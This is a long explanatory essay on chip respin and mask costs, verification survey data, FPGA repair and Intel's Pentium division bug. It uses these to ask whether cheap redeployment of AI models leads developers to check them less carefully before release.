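# Chip respin costs and cheap AI redeployment: does the price of repair decide how carefully systems are checked?

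## What is a chip respin, and what does it cost?

A respin is another manufacturing pass for a computer chip, using a partly or wholly remade set of masks to correct the design. Masks are the patterned plates, one for each printed layer, that transfer a design onto silicon. A full mask set for the most advanced chips costs tens of millions of dollars, and each pass through the factory takes months. By contrast, when an artificial intelligence (AI) model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can often change it within hours, and users may not notice.

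These facts may explain why chip companies check their designs so heavily before manufacture, while AI developers check less before release. The argument is that mistakes found after manufacture are very expensive to fix, whereas AI developers can fix many mistakes cheaply after release and so have less reason to find them beforehand. If that is correct, the care each industry takes depends largely on the price of repair, and anything that made failures more expensive for AI developers should make them check harder.

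The parts of this argument have appeared separately. A former hardware engineer, commenting on the forum LessWrong, made the causal claim about chips, which is that companies put a lot of effort into checking designs beforehand because fabrication is expensive. The engineer said a typical team has more people testing the design than creating it. But the engineer saw a similarity with AI rather than a difference. In both fields, the critical test comes only after design and validation are over, for chips because they are so expensive to make and for advanced AI because its dangers arise in use. On that view, an AI developer has a strong reason to check early, whatever repairs cost.

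In *Phase 3 Begins*, an essay for a Harvard course on AI and computer design, Reddi and Tschand (2024) tell students that a software bug takes seconds to fix and recompile, whereas another hardware iteration takes months and millions of dollars. The course calls this the "irrevocability constraint". *When Physics Becomes the Bottleneck* (2024), also from the course, says that a company can no longer patch the hardware once it has sent the design to the factory. The comparison is with ordinary software, which people write line by line. Nobody writes an AI model's behaviour that way, so the comparison doesn't show whether a model's faults are as easy to fix.

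### From specification to production

A chip project starts with a specification of what the chip must do. Engineers turn it into code in a hardware description language such as Verilog, at a level of detail called register transfer level (RTL). The code resembles a program but describes circuits that all work at the same time. In an example from Reddi and Tschand, about a dozen lines define an eight-bit counter, which in silicon becomes a physical register that goes up by one at every clock tick. Modern processors take millions of lines.

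Functional verification means checking, before manufacture, that the design behaves as specified. Much of it is simulation. Verification engineers run the RTL on ordinary computers, feed it inputs (many of them random within legal limits), and compare the results with the specification. They also track coverage, a record of which parts of the design and which situations their tests have reached. For small critical blocks, they also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a property holds for every possible input, for example that two units never control a shared connection at once.

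Neither method can determine whether a whole chip is correct. Reddi and Tschand's *The Trust Problem* gives the example of a simple 32-bit processor. Its 32 registers of 32 bits hold 1,024 bits, a one-kilobyte cache holds another 8,192, and the remaining parts bring the total to about 10,000, which gives 2^10,000 possible states. A tester who checked a billion states a second for the age of the universe would check about 2^88 of them. Engineers therefore have to choose what to check and when to stop, and somebody has to decide how much to spend on verification.

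Software tools then translate the RTL into a list of logic gates, a step called synthesis, and other tools place the gates on the silicon and route the wires between them. A problem at any of these stages sends the team back to an earlier one. *Why You Can't Benchmark AI for Hardware Like You Do for Software* (2024) contrasts a programmer's loop of writing, running and fixing code with a chip team's loop, which goes through synthesis, timing checks, simulation, coverage checks, placement and physical checks before the team knows whether it must return to the RTL. A last round of tests, called signoff, covers timing at high and low temperatures and voltages, the factory's rules on shapes and spacing, and whether the layout matches the list of gates. All of this relies on models of how silicon behaves, and real silicon differs from them slightly.

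At tapeout the company sends the factory the finished design, a file that describes every shape on every layer. A mask maker uses the file to make the masks. The factory then builds the chip from the bottom up. For each of dozens of layers, it projects a mask's pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, then etches or deposits material to match the pattern. Finally, it cuts up the wafer (the disc of silicon that carries many copies of the chip) and packages the pieces. Reddi and Tschand put the wait at three to six months. It can be longer when factories are short of capacity. Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff, writing during the chip shortage that began in 2020, argued that computer architects should treat supply conditions as a design constraint.

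The first chips to come back from the factory are called first silicon. Engineers run real programs on them in a laboratory, which tests far more of the chip's behavior per second than simulation does, although the engineers can no longer inspect every signal. If they find no serious defect, the company can start production, and the project counts as a first-silicon success. Industry surveys track how often this happens. If they do find a serious defect, the chip needs a respin, in which the engineers find the cause, correct the design, verify the correction, order new masks and wait for the factory to make new chips. A defect that the laboratory also misses and that reaches users is called an escape. It can lead to field replacement, in which the company recalls and replaces products that customers already have, as Intel did with its Pentium processor in the 1990s and its Cougar Point chipset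 in 2011.

An AI model like those behind chatbots is trained in two stages, neither of which involves a factory. In pretraining, a program adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. In post-training, smaller adjustments based on examples and graded answers shape how the model responds to people. Once the model is in service, the developer also places written instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of each conversation. To fix a fault, the developer can reword the system prompt, do more post-training or, in the extreme case, pretrain a new model. Redeployment means replacing or altering a model in service by any of these methods. Rewording the prompt is quick because the model runs on machines that the developer controls. Pretraining a new model can take as long as producing a chip.

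### The price of a mask set

Prices for masks vary enormously with the generation of the manufacturing process. Chip makers label generations in nanometres (nm), a smaller number for a newer process, though the label no longer matches any one measurement on the chip. In 2022 SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*, an article in an industry newsletter, gave these figures for a full set:

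| Generation | Price of a mask set |
|---|---|
| 90 to 45 nm | hundreds of thousands of dollars |
| 28 nm | over $1 million |
| 7 nm | over $10 million |
| 3 nm | towards $40 million |

Mask sets have become more expensive partly because they contain more masks. A leading-edge process prints more than 60 layers, and each needs its own mask. If a set of 60 masks costs $40 million, the average mask costs about $670,000. Masks for the finest layers cost well over that, and those for the coarse upper layers cost less.

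These round numbers come from one newsletter, and other estimates are lower. Reddi and Tschand give $5 million to $10 million for "advanced nodes" without saying which nodes they mean. The two sources nearly agree if the range is for 7 nm, but differ by a factor of four or more if it is for 3 nm.

Most later figures cover more than masks. In February 2025 Reuters reported that OpenAI was about to finish designing its first chip, for a 3 nm process. According to Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters*, taping out costs tens of millions of dollars, usually takes about six months, and may have to be repeated if the chip does not work. That fits the SemiAnalysis price. For 2 nm and below, Semiconductor Engineering's *Challenges In Scaling Chips To 2nm And Below* puts the total cost from design to working silicon at more than $100 million, including engineers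 and their tools.

A mask set is a major expense for a start-up but a negligible one for a company with large sales. SemiAnalysis had worked with several start-ups that developed 7 nm chips for $50 million to $75 million each, including all software, design and tapeout. A $10 million mask set is between 13% and 20% of such a budget, so a second full set could use up the investors' remaining money. A company with large sales can spread the expense over more wafers. A $40 million set adds $40,000 to the cost of each wafer if the company makes 1,000 of them, but only $400 if it makes 100,000.

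The same article lists design validation and verification as the largest single cost of a new chip, ahead of the masks. A company that spent more on checking than a new mask set costs, only to avoid buying one, would lose money. This comparison is imperfect because an unverified design would need many respins and might never work at all, but it is a reason to look for a larger cost than the masks to explain why companies spend so much on checking.

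### Partial respins and other repairs

A company with a critical bug in its silicon can often reuse part of its earlier work, although Reddi and Tschand tell their students that it has to start over. The lowest layers of a chip, the base layers, form the transistors, and the metal layers above them are the wiring. If a correction changes only the wiring, the masks for the base layers stay valid, so the company buys fewer new ones. If the factory has also held back some wafers with finished transistors but no wiring, it can add the new wiring to those and save the weeks it takes to make the transistors.

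Suppose a correction to a 3 nm chip changes five of the 60 masks, all for wiring. At the average price above, the new masks would cost about $3.3 million, and probably less, because the upper metal layers have coarser patterns. Designers prepare for such repairs by scattering spare logic gates across the base layers. These gates do nothing in the original design, but a later wiring change can put some of them to use.

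People who have worked on chips disagree about how typical cheap respins are. One reader commenting on the SemiAnalysis article argued that about 99% of a mask normally stays the same when a team corrects it, so a respin should add only a small fraction to the cost of the first set. Another agreed that metal-only changes are cheaper and quicker, but wrote that in every team they had worked with, "respin" meant changing the base layers and most of the lower metal as well. If so, a respin at an advanced generation costs nearly as much as a complete new set. Neither reader gave prices. Both accounts could be right if teams meet different kinds of bug, and a company cannot know before tapeout which kind it will have.

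Some faults can be fixed without new masks. Many chips depend on firmware, software stored on the device that can avoid a faulty feature or switch it off. Large processors also contain microcode, internal instructions that determine how the processor carries out its more complicated commands, and the manufacturer can issue a new version for the computer to load each time it starts. A more radical option is to make part of the chip reprogrammable. An FPGA is a chip whose logic customers can reprogram after they buy it. QuickLogic (2026) sells blocks of this kind of logic for use inside larger chips and lists updates after manufacture among their benefits.

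Such repairs slow the chip, take up silicon area or remove features, and they cannot fix every fault. Meltdown and Spectre, for example, were security flaws in how processors guess which instructions they will need and execute them early, and they affected billions of processors. Reddi and Tschand note that software changes helped but left the underlying weakness in the silicon.

How hard a chip is to change after tapeout therefore varies, and it depends partly on how much area the company gave to spare gates and how much of the chip's behaviour it left to firmware. Because a chip maker can spend money on making mistakes cheaper to repair as well as on finding them, it is too simple to treat the cost of repair as fixed and the company as only responding to it.

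### What a delay costs

The larger cost of a respin is usually time. A rough formula for it is

cost of delay = S × m × (t / 12) × (1 − r)

where S is the chip's expected sales per year, m is the gross margin (the share of each sale left after the cost of making the product), t is the delay in months, and r is the share of the delayed sales that the company recovers later.

A hypothetical chip with sales of $1 billion a year and a 60% margin earns $600 million a year before overheads, so each month of delay could cost up to $50 million. A three-month delay could cost up to $150 million, almost four times the price of a $40 million mask set.

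That is an upper limit, because it sets r at zero. Customers with no good alternative will wait, so most of the sales will be late rather than lost. In this example, the company would have to recover about 73% of the delayed sales before the loss from delay fell to the price of the masks. Whether it can depends on the market. A phone maker with a fixed launch date will use a rival's chip in this year's phone and won't buy extra chips next year to make up for it. A successor chip may also arrive on its original schedule, which would shorten the late chip's time on the market by the length of the delay.

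Whether the delay or the masks cost more also depends on the chip's sales. With a 60% margin and no lost sales recovered later, a three-month delay costs more than a $40 million mask set once annual sales exceed about $267 million. Below that, the masks cost more, unless the cost of the delay includes the salaries of engineers waiting for the factory. The threshold is far lower on an older process. A 28 nm chip with annual sales of only $50 million would lose up to $7.5 million in three months, while new masks would cost a little over $1 million.

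Companies can pay extra to have their first chips made faster, according to the Reuters report on OpenAI's chip, which suggests that time is valuable to them. Faster design also makes the wait for the factory longer relative to design time. OpenAI has since announced that Jalapeño, a chip it developed with Broadcom, went from initial design to tapeout in nine months, with OpenAI's own models speeding up the work. If a pass through the factory takes six months, one full respin of a chip like that would add two-thirds of the time the design took.

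### Ice Lake, Sapphire Rapids and Blackwell

Intel's Ice Lake server processor shows how repeated respins can delay a product. Intel first powered on the chip in December 2018, launched it in April 2021 and reached large volumes only in the second half of that year. SemiAnalysis counted six revisions before the chip shipped. Each revision needed at least some new masks, another run of wafers and another round of packaging, which together take a few months.

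Its successor, Sapphire Rapids, fared worse. Intel had first silicon in June 2020 and was still revising the design and masks in mid-2022. By then SemiAnalysis listed twelve steppings, or successive versions of the chip: A0, A1, B0, C0, C1, C2, D0, E0, E2, E3, E4 and E5. Under the most common naming scheme, a new letter marks a change to the base layers and a new number marks a change to the metal layers only. If Intel followed that scheme here, four of the eleven revisions changed the base layers, which is the expensive kind of change.

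SemiAnalysis blamed weak verification and validation at Intel, and said Nvidia often needs less than a year for the same work. A reader objected that Sapphire Rapids is harder to verify because it contains many more kinds of specialised unit than an Nvidia processor, and that Apple or Qualcomm would be a fairer comparison. The article is more persuasive on costs. It argues that Intel sells so many processors that the price of the revised masks hardly mattered, but that the lost time seriously damaged the company's competitive position. This matches what the formula predicts for a chip with very large sales.

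The case of Blackwell, the generation of AI processors Nvidia planned to release in 2024, is better documented because Nvidia had to report it to investors. At the start of August that year, the news site The Information reported a design flaw. Wong (2024), in *Nvidia’s upcoming AI chips reportedly face delay of 3 months or more*, relayed the site's account that Nvidia had told Microsoft of a delay and that large shipments would not come before the first quarter of 2025. The next day Patel, Chu and Nishball (2024), in *Nvidia's Blackwell Reworked*, described the likely causes. Blackwell's package joins its two main pieces of silicon with small silicon bridges, and the assembly was bending because its materials expand at different rates when heated. They also reported a rumour that Nvidia was redesigning both the bridges and the top few metal layers of the processor.

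On 28 August Nvidia confirmed that it had changed the Blackwell mask "to improve production yield" (yield is the share of manufactured chips that work). It expected to increase production from the fourth quarter of its financial year, November 2024 to January 2025, and to ship several billion dollars' worth of the chips in that quarter. An analyst quoted by Fierce Sensors thought the mask change had undoubtedly delayed the company by months. The outlet compared the old and new schedules and put the delay at about three months.

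This seems to have been a partial respin. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a press report that the problem was in the metal layers and that no new tapeout was needed. Even so, it was expensive. Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2024), its quarterly report to the American securities regulator, shows provisions of $908 million in that quarter for inventory and excess purchase commitments, and $1.3 billion over the half-year, mainly because of low-yielding Blackwell material. Net of sales of inventory that Nvidia had previously written down, the provisions lowered its gross margin for the quarter by 2.7 percentage points. The quarter's provisions equal the price of more than twenty 3 nm mask sets.

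The $908 million is not the cost of the respin, because it includes some provisions unrelated to Blackwell and reflects chips and materials that Nvidia had already paid for when the yield turned out to be low. It also leaves out the loss from delayed sales, which was probably smaller than the formula's upper limit. Nvidia had record revenue of $30.0 billion in the same quarter. Demand for Blackwell was well above supply, and few of the waiting customers could buy elsewhere. Patel and colleagues also expected extra shipments of the previous generation, Hopper, to make up for part of the shortfall.

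Blackwell was not a failure of functional verification either. TechRadar's *100% Nvidia's fault* reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the chip worked, and that the flaw had lowered the yield and was entirely Nvidia's fault. According to Quartz, he had told analysts in August that no functional changes were necessary. A chip can match its specification and still be hard to manufacture, so checking the RTL against the specification would not have caught this fault. The case is good evidence of what a late mask change can cost a company with a product in heavy demand, but not of how much Nvidia would have saved by doing more functional verification.

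## How much checking do chip makers pay for, and does it work?

Most public figures on functional verification come from one survey. Siemens EDA (electronic design automation), which sells software for designing and verifying chips, ran it with the Wilson Research Group nine times between 2007 and 2024, and again in 2026. They modelled it on Collett International Research's studies from 2002 and 2004.

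The latest survey had 604 participants, 320 working on IC/ASIC projects and 284 on FPGA projects, according to Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). IC/ASIC stands for integrated circuits and application-specific integrated circuits, which here means chips whose logic cannot change after manufacture, or fixed chips for short. Mentor's *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (2020), from the Siemens subsidiary that became Siemens EDA, lists verification engineers, managers, system architects and software engineers among the participants. The survey covers how many engineers a project has, how they spend their time, whether the project is late, how many passes through the factory it needs before production, and what went wrong.

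Participants in the 2026 survey described their "current most important design and verification flow" (Siemens, *AI in Functional Verification*, 2026). A company's most important chips are probably harder to design and verify than its average ones, so the survey may overstate both how much checking is normal and how often chips fail. The percentages also count people rather than chips, and several participants could be working on the same chip.

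Siemens has a commercial interest in the results, because a falling success rate helps it sell verification tools. Flaherty reports in *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* that the head of Siemens' verification business cited the 2024 figures while promoting a new suite of AI-based tools. Siemens writes the questions and analyses the answers, and Wilson conducts the survey. According to Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), Siemens kept its sales teams' customer list out of the sample to limit bias. But the older samples included members of the Verification Academy, a training site that Siemens set up. Engineers at Cadence and Synopsys, which compete with Siemens, accept that success rates are falling, but those companies sell verification tools too.

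Siemens also changed how it recruited survey participants. Up to 2022 it used industry lists, and from 2024 it used a sample provider, a firm that finds people who meet set criteria. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) says that the wording of recurring questions stayed the same, but that the new method seems to have brought in more people with responsibility for whole systems, so Siemens warns against comparing exact figures across the change. This account does not fully match Siemens' 2024 reports, which still describe a sample from industry lists. Some questions in 2024 also had many missing answers, while in 2026 no question had more than about 10% missing.

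### Engineers and time

The survey measures verification in people and time, not dollars. In 2026, verification took about half of project time. The most detailed staffing figures are from 2022, in *Part 8* of a Siemens series of posts on that year's survey. Harry Foster, Siemens' chief scientist for verification, reported that an average IC/ASIC project had about one verification engineer for every design engineer at its busiest point. He wrote that five to one is not unusual for processors. Design engineers also spent 49% of their time on verification.

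Together these figures suggest that verification takes about 75% of engineers' time on an average project, where verification engineers make up half the team and design engineers spend 49% of their time on verification. On processor projects with five verification engineers to each design engineer, it would take over 90%, if design engineers there divide their time in the same way. Both estimates are rough because the ratios describe the peak of a project, not its whole length.

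An estimate of 75% is close to what people in the industry already believe. Siemens' *Part 3* explains that the company avoids asking participants directly how much effort goes into verification because so many articles on the subject open with a figure of 70% that participants would be inclined to repeat it.

On these figures, a hypothetical team of 100 engineers who each cost $250,000 a year would cost $50 million over two years, including about $37 million for verification. That is close to the price of a 3 nm mask set and many times the price of a 28 nm set.

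Companies did most of the extra hiring of verification engineers before 2014. Siemens found that the number of verification engineers on a project grew by 12.6% a year between 2007 and 2014, compared with 3.8% for design engineers, and then levelled off near parity. At that rate, a verification team more than doubles in seven years. From 2007 to 2022, the rates were 6.2% and 2.7%. Since the two groups ended near parity, this implies that projects in 2007 had about six verification engineers for every ten design engineers.

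### First-silicon success

The hiring did not raise the share of chips that worked first time. According to Siemens' *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*, first-silicon success stayed between 30% and 33% from the 2010 survey to the 2020 one, apart from 26% in 2018. It has since fallen to 5%, the newest figure, which Foster announced in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). The table compares this figure with the earlier results and the nearest equivalent for FPGAs, the share of projects with no "non-trivial" bug escape. The sample size for 2022 comes from SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*.

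| Survey | Participants | Recruitment | Fixed chips: first-silicon success | FPGAs: no non-trivial escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,492 | industry lists | 32% | 17% |
| 2022 | 980 | industry lists | 24% | 16% |
| 2024 | 597 | sample provider | 14.4% | 13% |
| 2026 | 604 | sample provider | 5% | not stated |

The recruitment method changed only between the surveys that reported 24% and 14.4%. The earlier and later falls, of 8 and 9.4 points, each compare surveys that recruited in the same way, so the new method cannot explain the whole decline.

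The latest fall is probably not due to chance. Five per cent of 320 is only 16 people, so the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 8%. But even if as few as 200 of the participants in 2024 worked on fixed chips, random sampling would produce a gap this large less than one time in a thousand.

A change in who took part is more plausible. Siemens reports increased participation from people working on central processors, graphics processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to verify. A sample with more of them would have a lower success rate even if no team had become worse. But this can explain only part of the fall. Kinds of project that still succeeded at the 2024 rate could make up at most about a third of the 2026 sample, even if every other project failed.

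The success rate is also a harsh measure of verification, because a single serious bug is enough to make a project fail. Suppose that serious bugs remain in designs at random, with an average of λ per chip at tapeout. The chance that a chip has none is then

p = e^(−λ)

A success rate of 32% corresponds to an average of 1.1 remaining bugs, and 5% to an average of 3.0. If a project started with 1,000 serious bugs (a made-up number), its engineers removed 99.9% of them in the first case and 99.7% in the second. Engineers can therefore find nearly every bug and still have to respin most chips.

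Either the additional verification engineers achieved little during the flat decade before 2020, or they achieved enough to keep up with designs that were becoming harder. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) takes the second view. The growth in chip size makes that view more likely, but it can't be tested directly because no company builds the same modern chip with both 2007 methods and current ones. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that projects using formal verification and other advanced methods had fewer respins in 2024. This is weak evidence that the methods work, because the teams that can afford them may also have better designers.

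### What goes wrong

A respin can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100. Logic and functional flaws, which functional verification looks for, are the most common. Siemens' *Part 12* (2023) reports that respins due to analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals instead of ones and zeros, rose sharply in 2020. Foster wondered whether the rise was an anomaly, but it appeared again in 2022. Processes of 7 nm and below accounted for only about 16% of the cases, and nearly half of the designs with under a million gates had needed a respin for an analog fault. Clarke reports that by 2024 logic errors were stable or falling as a cause, while faults in yield, reliability, safety and security were rising. Participants in 2026 also blamed firmware, power, clocking and timing.

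Many of the logic flaws start in the specification. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Trouble Ahead For IC Verification*, Arturo Salz of Synopsys attributed more than 60% of respins to specification problems, including misreadings and mid-project changes. In the same publication's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, his colleague Frank Schirrmeister cited the 2024 survey and put design errors due to changed specifications at 70%. Both figures loosely summarize overlapping survey answers. If they are even roughly right, more of the usual checking would have prevented fewer respins than the success rate suggests, because a team that simulates more can still build the wrong chip if the specification is wrong.

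Foster's main explanation for the decline is that chips have become systems. The product can still fail when its parts interact under real conditions, even if each block of the chip is correct, the tests reach full coverage, the formal proofs pass and the software starts up in emulation (running the design on special hardware before manufacture). Sigasi's *Verification is eating the schedule*, from another seller of design tools, notes that 84% of IC/ASIC projects in 2024 contained embedded processors, so the hardware has to be tested together with the software that runs on it. Siemens doesn't claim that complexity caused the decline. Several things changed at the same time, and the survey can't separate their effects.

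Other engineers put more weight on overstretched teams. Matt Graham of Cadence told Semiconductor Engineering that some companies had gone from one chip every 18 months to four or five a year, and that nobody was hiring enough people to keep up. Chris Mueth of Keysight described engineers under schedule pressure making educated guesses about what to simulate and what to skip. In 2024, 75% of IC/ASIC projects were late, compared with 66% in 2022, though the survey changed how it recruited participants between those years.

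If Graham is right, some companies were doing less checking per chip as mask sets were becoming more expensive. If the price of repair decided how carefully companies check, they should have been doing more. A shortage of engineers could explain this, since companies may want more checking than they can staff. They may also have gained more from an early launch than they lost on a respin. AI may ease the shortage. In 2026, 82.8% of participants used it in verification beyond trials, most often for debugging and writing tests, but only 9.0% had integrated it broadly into their work.

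A third explanation concerns newcomers to chip design. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, Foster wrote that the decline was especially sharp among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. He said many of them had learned to "ship fast, patch later" and underestimated how much verification a chip needs. He gave no separate success rate for them, and his remedy includes Siemens' products. But if he is right, these companies brought habits from a business where repairs are cheap into one where they are expensive, and did not change them before the first tapeout despite the price of masks.

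Newcomers may also count failures differently. Graham said that every systems company had at some point told him, "If we can fix it in software, it's not a bug." A company that writes all the software for its own chip can use that software to work around a fault that a company selling the same chip to others would have to correct. The two companies could therefore give opposite answers to the survey even if their chips were equally good.

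### Respins in the budget

Schirrmeister said that some large chip makers plan for as many as four respins. Semiconductor Engineering also reports that large systems companies budget for a respin when they design one-off chips for their own use. A second pass was already normal before the decline. Foster wrote in *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* that most successful designs had historically gone into production from the second version.

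A respin seems to be a normal part of chip development, since 95% of respondents report at least one, and a manager who plans for none will usually miss the schedule. It can even be sensible to tape out a design that will probably fail. Suppose that three more months of checking would raise the chance of first-silicon success from 5% to 15%, and that a respin takes six months and needs a new $40 million mask set. The extra checking would save an average of 0.6 months and $4 million in respins, but it would delay the first chips by three months. The company would therefore lose a net 2.4 months to save $4 million, so it should tape out now if a month is worth more than about $1.7 million. For the hypothetical chip with $1 billion in annual sales, a month was worth up to $50 million.

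The example uses invented probabilities and leaves out the cost of wafers and of the engineers who do the checking. It also leaves out an advantage of taping out early. Tests on first silicon expose the remaining bugs sooner than simulation does, so a company that plans for four respins is partly using manufacturing to test its design.

Even so, such a company can't skip verification. The first chips have to work well enough to test, because engineers can't look for other faults in a chip that doesn't start up. A team that found only one serious bug in each pass would also need far more than four passes. A start-up that could run out of money after one full respin can't afford this approach, so the usual argument for avoiding respins still applies to it.

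When a company plans for a respin, fixing bugs found in first silicon uses money already budgeted, so the bugs that matter most are the ones engineers miss, which reach customers. The survey doesn't report how many bugs reach customers in fixed chips, so it can't show how well verification protects users.

### FPGAs, where repair is cheap

FPGAs offer a partial test of whether cheap repair leads to less checking. Engineers write an FPGA's logic in the same kinds of language they use for a fixed chip, but they can correct a mistake by loading a new file, without buying masks or waiting for a factory.

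FPGA teams check less before they first run a design on hardware. According to Siemens' *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), many do as little verification as possible beforehand to reach the laboratory quickly, an approach that worked well when FPGAs were simpler. After the 2020 survey, Siemens judged that FPGA teams were about seven years behind IC/ASIC teams in this early checking but catching up fast. According to Sigasi's summary of the 2024 results, close to 80% of IC/ASIC projects used the Universal Verification Methodology, a standard framework for building tests, compared with close to 50% of FPGA projects.

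The two groups differ less in how engineers spend their time. FPGA design engineers spent 47% of their time on verification in 2020, and design engineers on fixed chips (IC/ASIC) spent 49% in 2022. Verification engineers in both groups spent 47% of their time on debugging in 2024. Use of formal tools was growing by about 7.5% a year on FPGA projects, and use of the main formal technique was growing by 5.8% a year on IC/ASIC projects. The group with the faster growth may still use the tools less.

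Cheap repair therefore seems to affect the timing of checks more than the amount. FPGA teams move work from the simulator to the laboratory, where tests run faster and a failed test costs little. But many bugs escape both. In 2024, 87% of FPGA projects had at least one non-trivial escape and 60% had two or more. Siemens reported in 2026 that escapes had risen since, but its summary gave no figure for the rise.

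The formula used above for remaining bugs fits these figures well. If 13% of projects have no escapes, the formula gives an average of about 2.0 escapes per project and predicts that 60% of projects will have two or more, which matches the survey. So the typical FPGA product in the survey reached users with about two bugs that its makers considered significant.

The success rates for FPGAs and fixed chips measure different things. An FPGA project fails if a bug reaches customers, while a fixed chip fails if it needs a respin, even when engineers catch the fault before production. A fixed chip that ships without a flaw after four respins therefore counts as a failure, while an FPGA design that is corrected forty times in the laboratory and then ships without a flaw counts as a success. Dempsey (2020), in *Less than one-in-five FPGA projects avoid bug escapes*, nonetheless called first-silicon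 success a "broadly comparable metric", and Foster concluded in a report for the same year that FPGA projects did worse. In 2024 the two rates were almost equal, at 14.4% and 13%, but this doesn't mean that users of fixed chips met as many bugs. Comparing them would require survey data on escapes from both groups.

FPGA and custom-chip projects also differ in ways other than repair cost. Companies often choose FPGAs for products that sell in small numbers, because an FPGA avoids the large fixed costs of a custom chip. Such a product may not earn enough to pay for a big verification team, whatever its repairs cost. Companies may also choose FPGAs because they expect their requirements to change, and their bugs may come from those changes.

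Some FPGAs are also expensive to repair. Siemens' *Part 2*, on the 2022 survey, gives the example of military and aerospace equipment, where engineers who remove a cover to update an FPGA must then revalidate the entire system. FPGA projects were also more likely to follow a safety standard in 2024, when 63% followed at least one, compared with 44% of IC/ASIC projects. Revalidation and safety standards give these teams reasons to check their designs that are unrelated to masks. Without those reasons, the difference in early checking between FPGA and IC/ASIC projects might be larger.

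FPGA teams have been adopting the methods of fixed-chip design, even though reprogramming an FPGA needs no masks and so they don't face the price of a respin. From 2012 to 2020 the number of verification engineers on FPGA projects grew by 5.5% a year, against 1.5% for design engineers, and the use of formal property checking was growing by 10% a year. Foster attributes the change to complexity, since the larger FPGAs contain processors and many parts that run on separate clocks, and some of the resulting faults are hard to reproduce in the laboratory. Loading a correction may take minutes, but engineers first have to find the cause on a running chip where they can see few of the signals. Teams apparently adopted the new methods because this search had become harder.

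## Did the cost of respins make chip checking rigorous?

The best-documented change in how chip companies check designs is Intel's adoption of formal verification from the mid-1990s. It came after a respin that cost Intel very little and a field replacement that cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. If the price of respins had made chip companies careful, the biggest changes should have followed expensive respins.

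### The Pentium division bug

Intel released the Pentium processor in 1993 with a faster method of dividing floating-point numbers, which are stored as a string of digits and an exponent, as in 6.02 × 10^23. Earlier Intel processors did long division in binary and produced one digit of the answer per clock cycle, while the Pentium produced two. In *Intel's $475 million error*, Shirriff used the pattern of transistors on the chip to work out how the new method operated and where it failed.

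Ordinary long division is slow because each digit has to be exactly right before the next step can start. The Pentium's method, called SRT, allows negative digits, so a later digit can correct an earlier one. If the answer is 29 and the first guess is 3 instead of 2, the next digit can be −1, since 3 × 10 − 1 = 29. Because a guess only has to be close, the chip can look it up in a table using just the first few digits of the divisor and the remainder.

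The table had 2,048 entries. Five that should have contained 2 contained 0, an error too large for later digits to correct, so any division that reached one of them gave a wrong answer. The best-known example is 4,195,835 / 3,145,727:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct | 1.33382045 |
| Flawed Pentium | 1.33373907 |

Multiplying the flawed result by 3,145,727 gives 4,195,579, which is 256 too small. Most wrong answers were much closer, with the error in the ninth or tenth digit.

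There are three accounts of how the mistake got in. Intel said that a script error had left five entries out of the table. Shirriff found 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless, in a pattern that suggests somebody used the wrong boundary line when calculating the table. Robert Colwell, an architect of Intel's next processor, wrote that engineers had shrunk the table late in the project because of a faulty proof, and that the testers trusted the proof and did not test the change thoroughly. Shirriff doubts Colwell's account because the older processor that supposedly supplied the table did not have one. It is also hard to see how shrinking the table would have saved space, since the corrected table took up about a third less circuitry than the flawed one.

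Simulation had little chance of finding the fault. Only about one in nine billion random divisions reached a bad entry, so a 95% chance of hitting one required about 27 billion divisions. At 30 clock cycles each, that is 810 billion cycles, more than three times the total simulation that *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* (Bentley, 2001) reports for that later and much larger project. A finished Pentium running at 60 MHz could do the same divisions in about four hours, although somebody would also have to check the answers against another machine. Testing finished chips in the laboratory was therefore a better way to catch this bug, but Intel did not find it until the chip was on sale.

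### Who paid, and for what

Intel found the fault in its own tests in mid-1994, considered it trivial ("This doesn't even qualify as an errata") and quietly corrected the circuit in new chips. In October a mathematics professor, Thomas Nicely, noticed that his Pentium gave the wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441. Intel's technical support brushed him off, so he emailed computer magazines and people in the field, and a trade newspaper ran the story on 7 November.

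At first Intel would replace a chip only if the customer could convince one of its engineers that they needed the accuracy. It calculated that a typical user would encounter the error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold Pentium computers but also had a competing processor, calculated that the error could occur every few days, and stopped shipping Pentium machines on 12 December. Shirriff mostly agrees with Intel's analysis, and Nicely appears to have been the only person to notice the bug in actual use. On 20 December Intel (1994) apologised for a policy that had "seemed arrogant and uncaring" and offered to replace the chip free for any owner who asked, for as long as they had the computer.

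In its 1994 accounts, Intel recorded a $475 million charge for replacement costs, replacement material and the reduced value of its inventory. The charge was equal to 43% of its research and development spending that year. Quarterly profit fell from $659 million to $372 million. Shareholders and consumers also sued, but the court had dismissed the shareholders' cases by February 1995, and Intel expected no serious loss from the others.

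New masks were a negligible part of the charge. Intel had corrected the design before the public heard of the fault, so it would have needed the masks even if it had never replaced a customer's chip. Their price isn't public, but SemiAnalysis puts a set for the 90 nm generation, about a decade newer, at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even at $1 million, a set would have been 0.2% of the charge.

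It mattered that Intel couldn't correct the Pentiums it had sold, because their microcode was in permanent memory. The Pentium Pro of 1995 had a small rewritable memory with space for 60 microcode instructions. Engineers had added it for testing, and after the division bug Intel realised that it could also use it for repairs. So Intel responded to an expensive bug partly by making it cheaper to fix later bugs that reached customers.

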